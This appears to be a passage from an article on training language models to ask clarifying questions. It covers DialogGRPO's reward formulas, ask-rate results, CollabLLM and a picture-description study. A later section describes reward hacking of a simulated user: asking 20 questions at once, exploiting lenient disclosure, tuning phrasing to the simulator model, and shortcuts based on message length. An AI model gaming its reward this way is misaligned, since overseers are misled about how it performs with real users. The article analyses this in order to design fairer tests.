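The score for a whole path is the answer coverage (F1) at its end, minus a small penalty λ for each question. The reward for a single question is

R = Q + α × (number of new facts, up to a cap),

where Q is the average score of a random sample of paths that continue from that question, and α sets how much an immediate discovery is worth. A question that reveals nothing gets the average Q of the questions at that point, minus λ.

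The method then turns each reward into an advantage,

A = (R − average R at this point) / standard deviation of R at this point,

and gives the question a training weight of exp(A/β), where β controls how strongly the method favours the best questions.

Suppose the tenant has revealed nothing yet, α is 0.10, λ is 0.05 and β is 1. The numbers for Q in this example are invented.

| Proposed question | New facts | Q | R | A | Training weight |
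|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do you earn, and has your landlord agreed? | 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 3.53 |
| Is anyone over 75? | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
| Who supplies your gas? | 0 | – | 0.825 | −1.19 | 0.31 |

The model learns from the first question almost 12 times as strongly as from the last. The example also shows a drawback of counting recovered facts for decisions like the grant, because the method scores the double question higher even though the question about age could settle the case by itself.

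The table below compares ask rates for different versions of Qwen3.5-27B. The third version uses extra computation during the conversation, without retraining, to plan questions that reduce its uncertainty. The fourth imitates the highest-scoring paths in the graph.

| Version | Goal unclear | Little more than a topic | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that permits questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
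| Planning to reduce uncertainty | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Imitation of the best paths | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Unlike the prompt, training got the model to ask about most incomplete requests but few complete ones. The trained model also recovered more facts per turn (0.76 and 0.87 on the two kinds of incomplete request), and its scores on six general tests of coding, maths and knowledge didn't fall.

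The model more likely learns to avoid needless questions from the practice conversations, which show it when to stop and answer, than from comparing questions with one another. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison, saying it suppresses questions when none of them would reveal much. But if all the questions at a point are equally useless, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, so the model still learns to ask them. Plain imitation was also almost as selective, asking a question on 16 of the 250 complete requests, compared with 13 for DialogGRPO.

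It is also unclear how much of the improvement in answers came from asking. When the goal was unclear, DialogGRPO raised answer coverage from 0.49 to 0.64. But coverage rose just as much, from 0.58 to 0.74, on complete requests, where the model hardly asked anything. Training apparently taught it to write answers that address more of the user's details. The stronger evidence that asking helped comes from requests that gave little more than a topic, where coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

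The test requests went through the same rewriting process as the training requests, so a model could take another shortcut. The vaguest requests are typically five to ten words or word fragments long, and a model could learn to ask whenever a message is short. A fairer test would include short requests that are complete, such as "Convert 5 miles to kilometres", and long ones that are missing just one decisive fact.

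The ability carried over only partly to other data. On AmbigQA, a collection of questions with several valid readings, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. A Gemma3-27B model trained the same way reached 34.4%. Some loss is natural because the models were trained on requests with missing information, not ambiguous wording.

### Training in live simulated conversations

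CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Shirley Wu and colleagues, instead has a simulated user talk to the model during training. It scores a reply by how the conversation might continue, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a better answer later. The model can also try questions that nobody wrote in advance, but running a simulated user throughout training takes more computation than preparing a graph once.

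Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CollabLLM raised the model's ask rate only to 3.2% when the goal was unclear and 4.4% when the request gave little more than a topic, while DialogGRPO raised it to 76.6% and 82.0%. The comparison favoured DialogGRPO, which was trained on the same kind of requests as those in the test, whereas CollabLLM's training covered document editing, programming and maths. When the goal was unclear, CollabLLM's answer coverage was nearly as high as DialogGRPO's (0.59 compared with 0.61), another sign that this measure doesn't depend much on asking.

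In October 2026, Pranav M R and colleagues used live conversations to train Qwen3-8B to ask what a picture should contain. In each round of training, the model held 32 conversations about each of eight requests. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, and it learned from the conversations that scored above the average for the same request. One version was trained with a patient simulated user and the other with the impatient one described earlier.

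With a patient user and one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, the patient-trained version 78.2%, and the impatient-trained version 76.4%. Without asking questions, all three recovered between 13% and 19%, so almost all of the improvement came from the conversation rather than better guessing.

Training with impatient users brought no clear advantage, even when the test user was impatient. With that test user, the model trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, and the model trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. This may be because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, which gave the model little reason to ask about the most important one first. Training with impatient users might work better for the heating grant, where the answer about age can end the conversation.

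Both versions also stopped too soon when they could choose how many questions to ask, and so recovered 7 to 13 points less. During training, they always asked a set number of questions unless the user gave up, so they got no practice in stopping once they had enough information.

### When a model learns its simulator

A model in training learns whatever raises its reward, including tricks that work only on the simulated user. If a simulated tenant answers every question in a message, however many there are, the model can learn to open with 20 questions on age, income, savings, health and anything else that might matter. Its final sufficiency will be nearly perfect, but many real tenants would leave the chat.

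Models can also learn to exploit other weaknesses in a simulator. If it reveals several facts when the model names only a topic, the model learns to ask broad questions, as may have happened with the picture assistant. If it never shows annoyance, the model can keep guessing without penalty. If it recognises some phrasings better than others, the model learns those phrasings. Live training gives a model more chances to find such tricks by trial and error. DialogGRPO's fixed graph limits what the model can try, but the model still learns any tricks already in the graph.

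Another problem with DialogGRPO is that GLM-5.1 both proposed the practice questions and served as the simulated user in the test. The trained model may therefore have learned to phrase questions in a way GLM-5.1 easily understands. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user is unusually cooperative and that the gains are probably an upper bound.

A retest therefore needs a simulated user with a different disclosure rule as well as a different language model, because a trick that exploits the rule will still work if only the language model changes. For example, the new user could answer only one question per message and reveal nothing decisive when the tested model names only a topic. The tester should test both the trained and the untrained model with both users. Suppose training raises final sufficiency from 50% to 90% with the original user, but only from 50% to 60% with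 the new one. Three quarters of the original gain then depended on how the original user behaved.

In the strongest check, Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 people describe pictures to the untrained model and the patient-trained one, for a total of 456 rounds. Both models kept asking questions until the person stopped or had answered 15. People got closer to the target picture with the trained model, so some of what it learned with its simulator also helped with real people.

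Training helped less with people than with simulated users. On a scale where 1 means identical, it improved the similarity between the result and the target by 0.014 to 0.034 with people, depending on the measure, and by 0.040 to 0.195 with simulated users. The model may have exploited its simulator, but the gap could also arise because the participants wrote their own opening descriptions and answered only about three questions per round with the trained model.

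Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. The simulator hadn't predicted this difference, because the simulated user's patience didn't depend on what the model asked. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The trained model's questions were also about 21 words longer, so some participants may have tired of them sooner.
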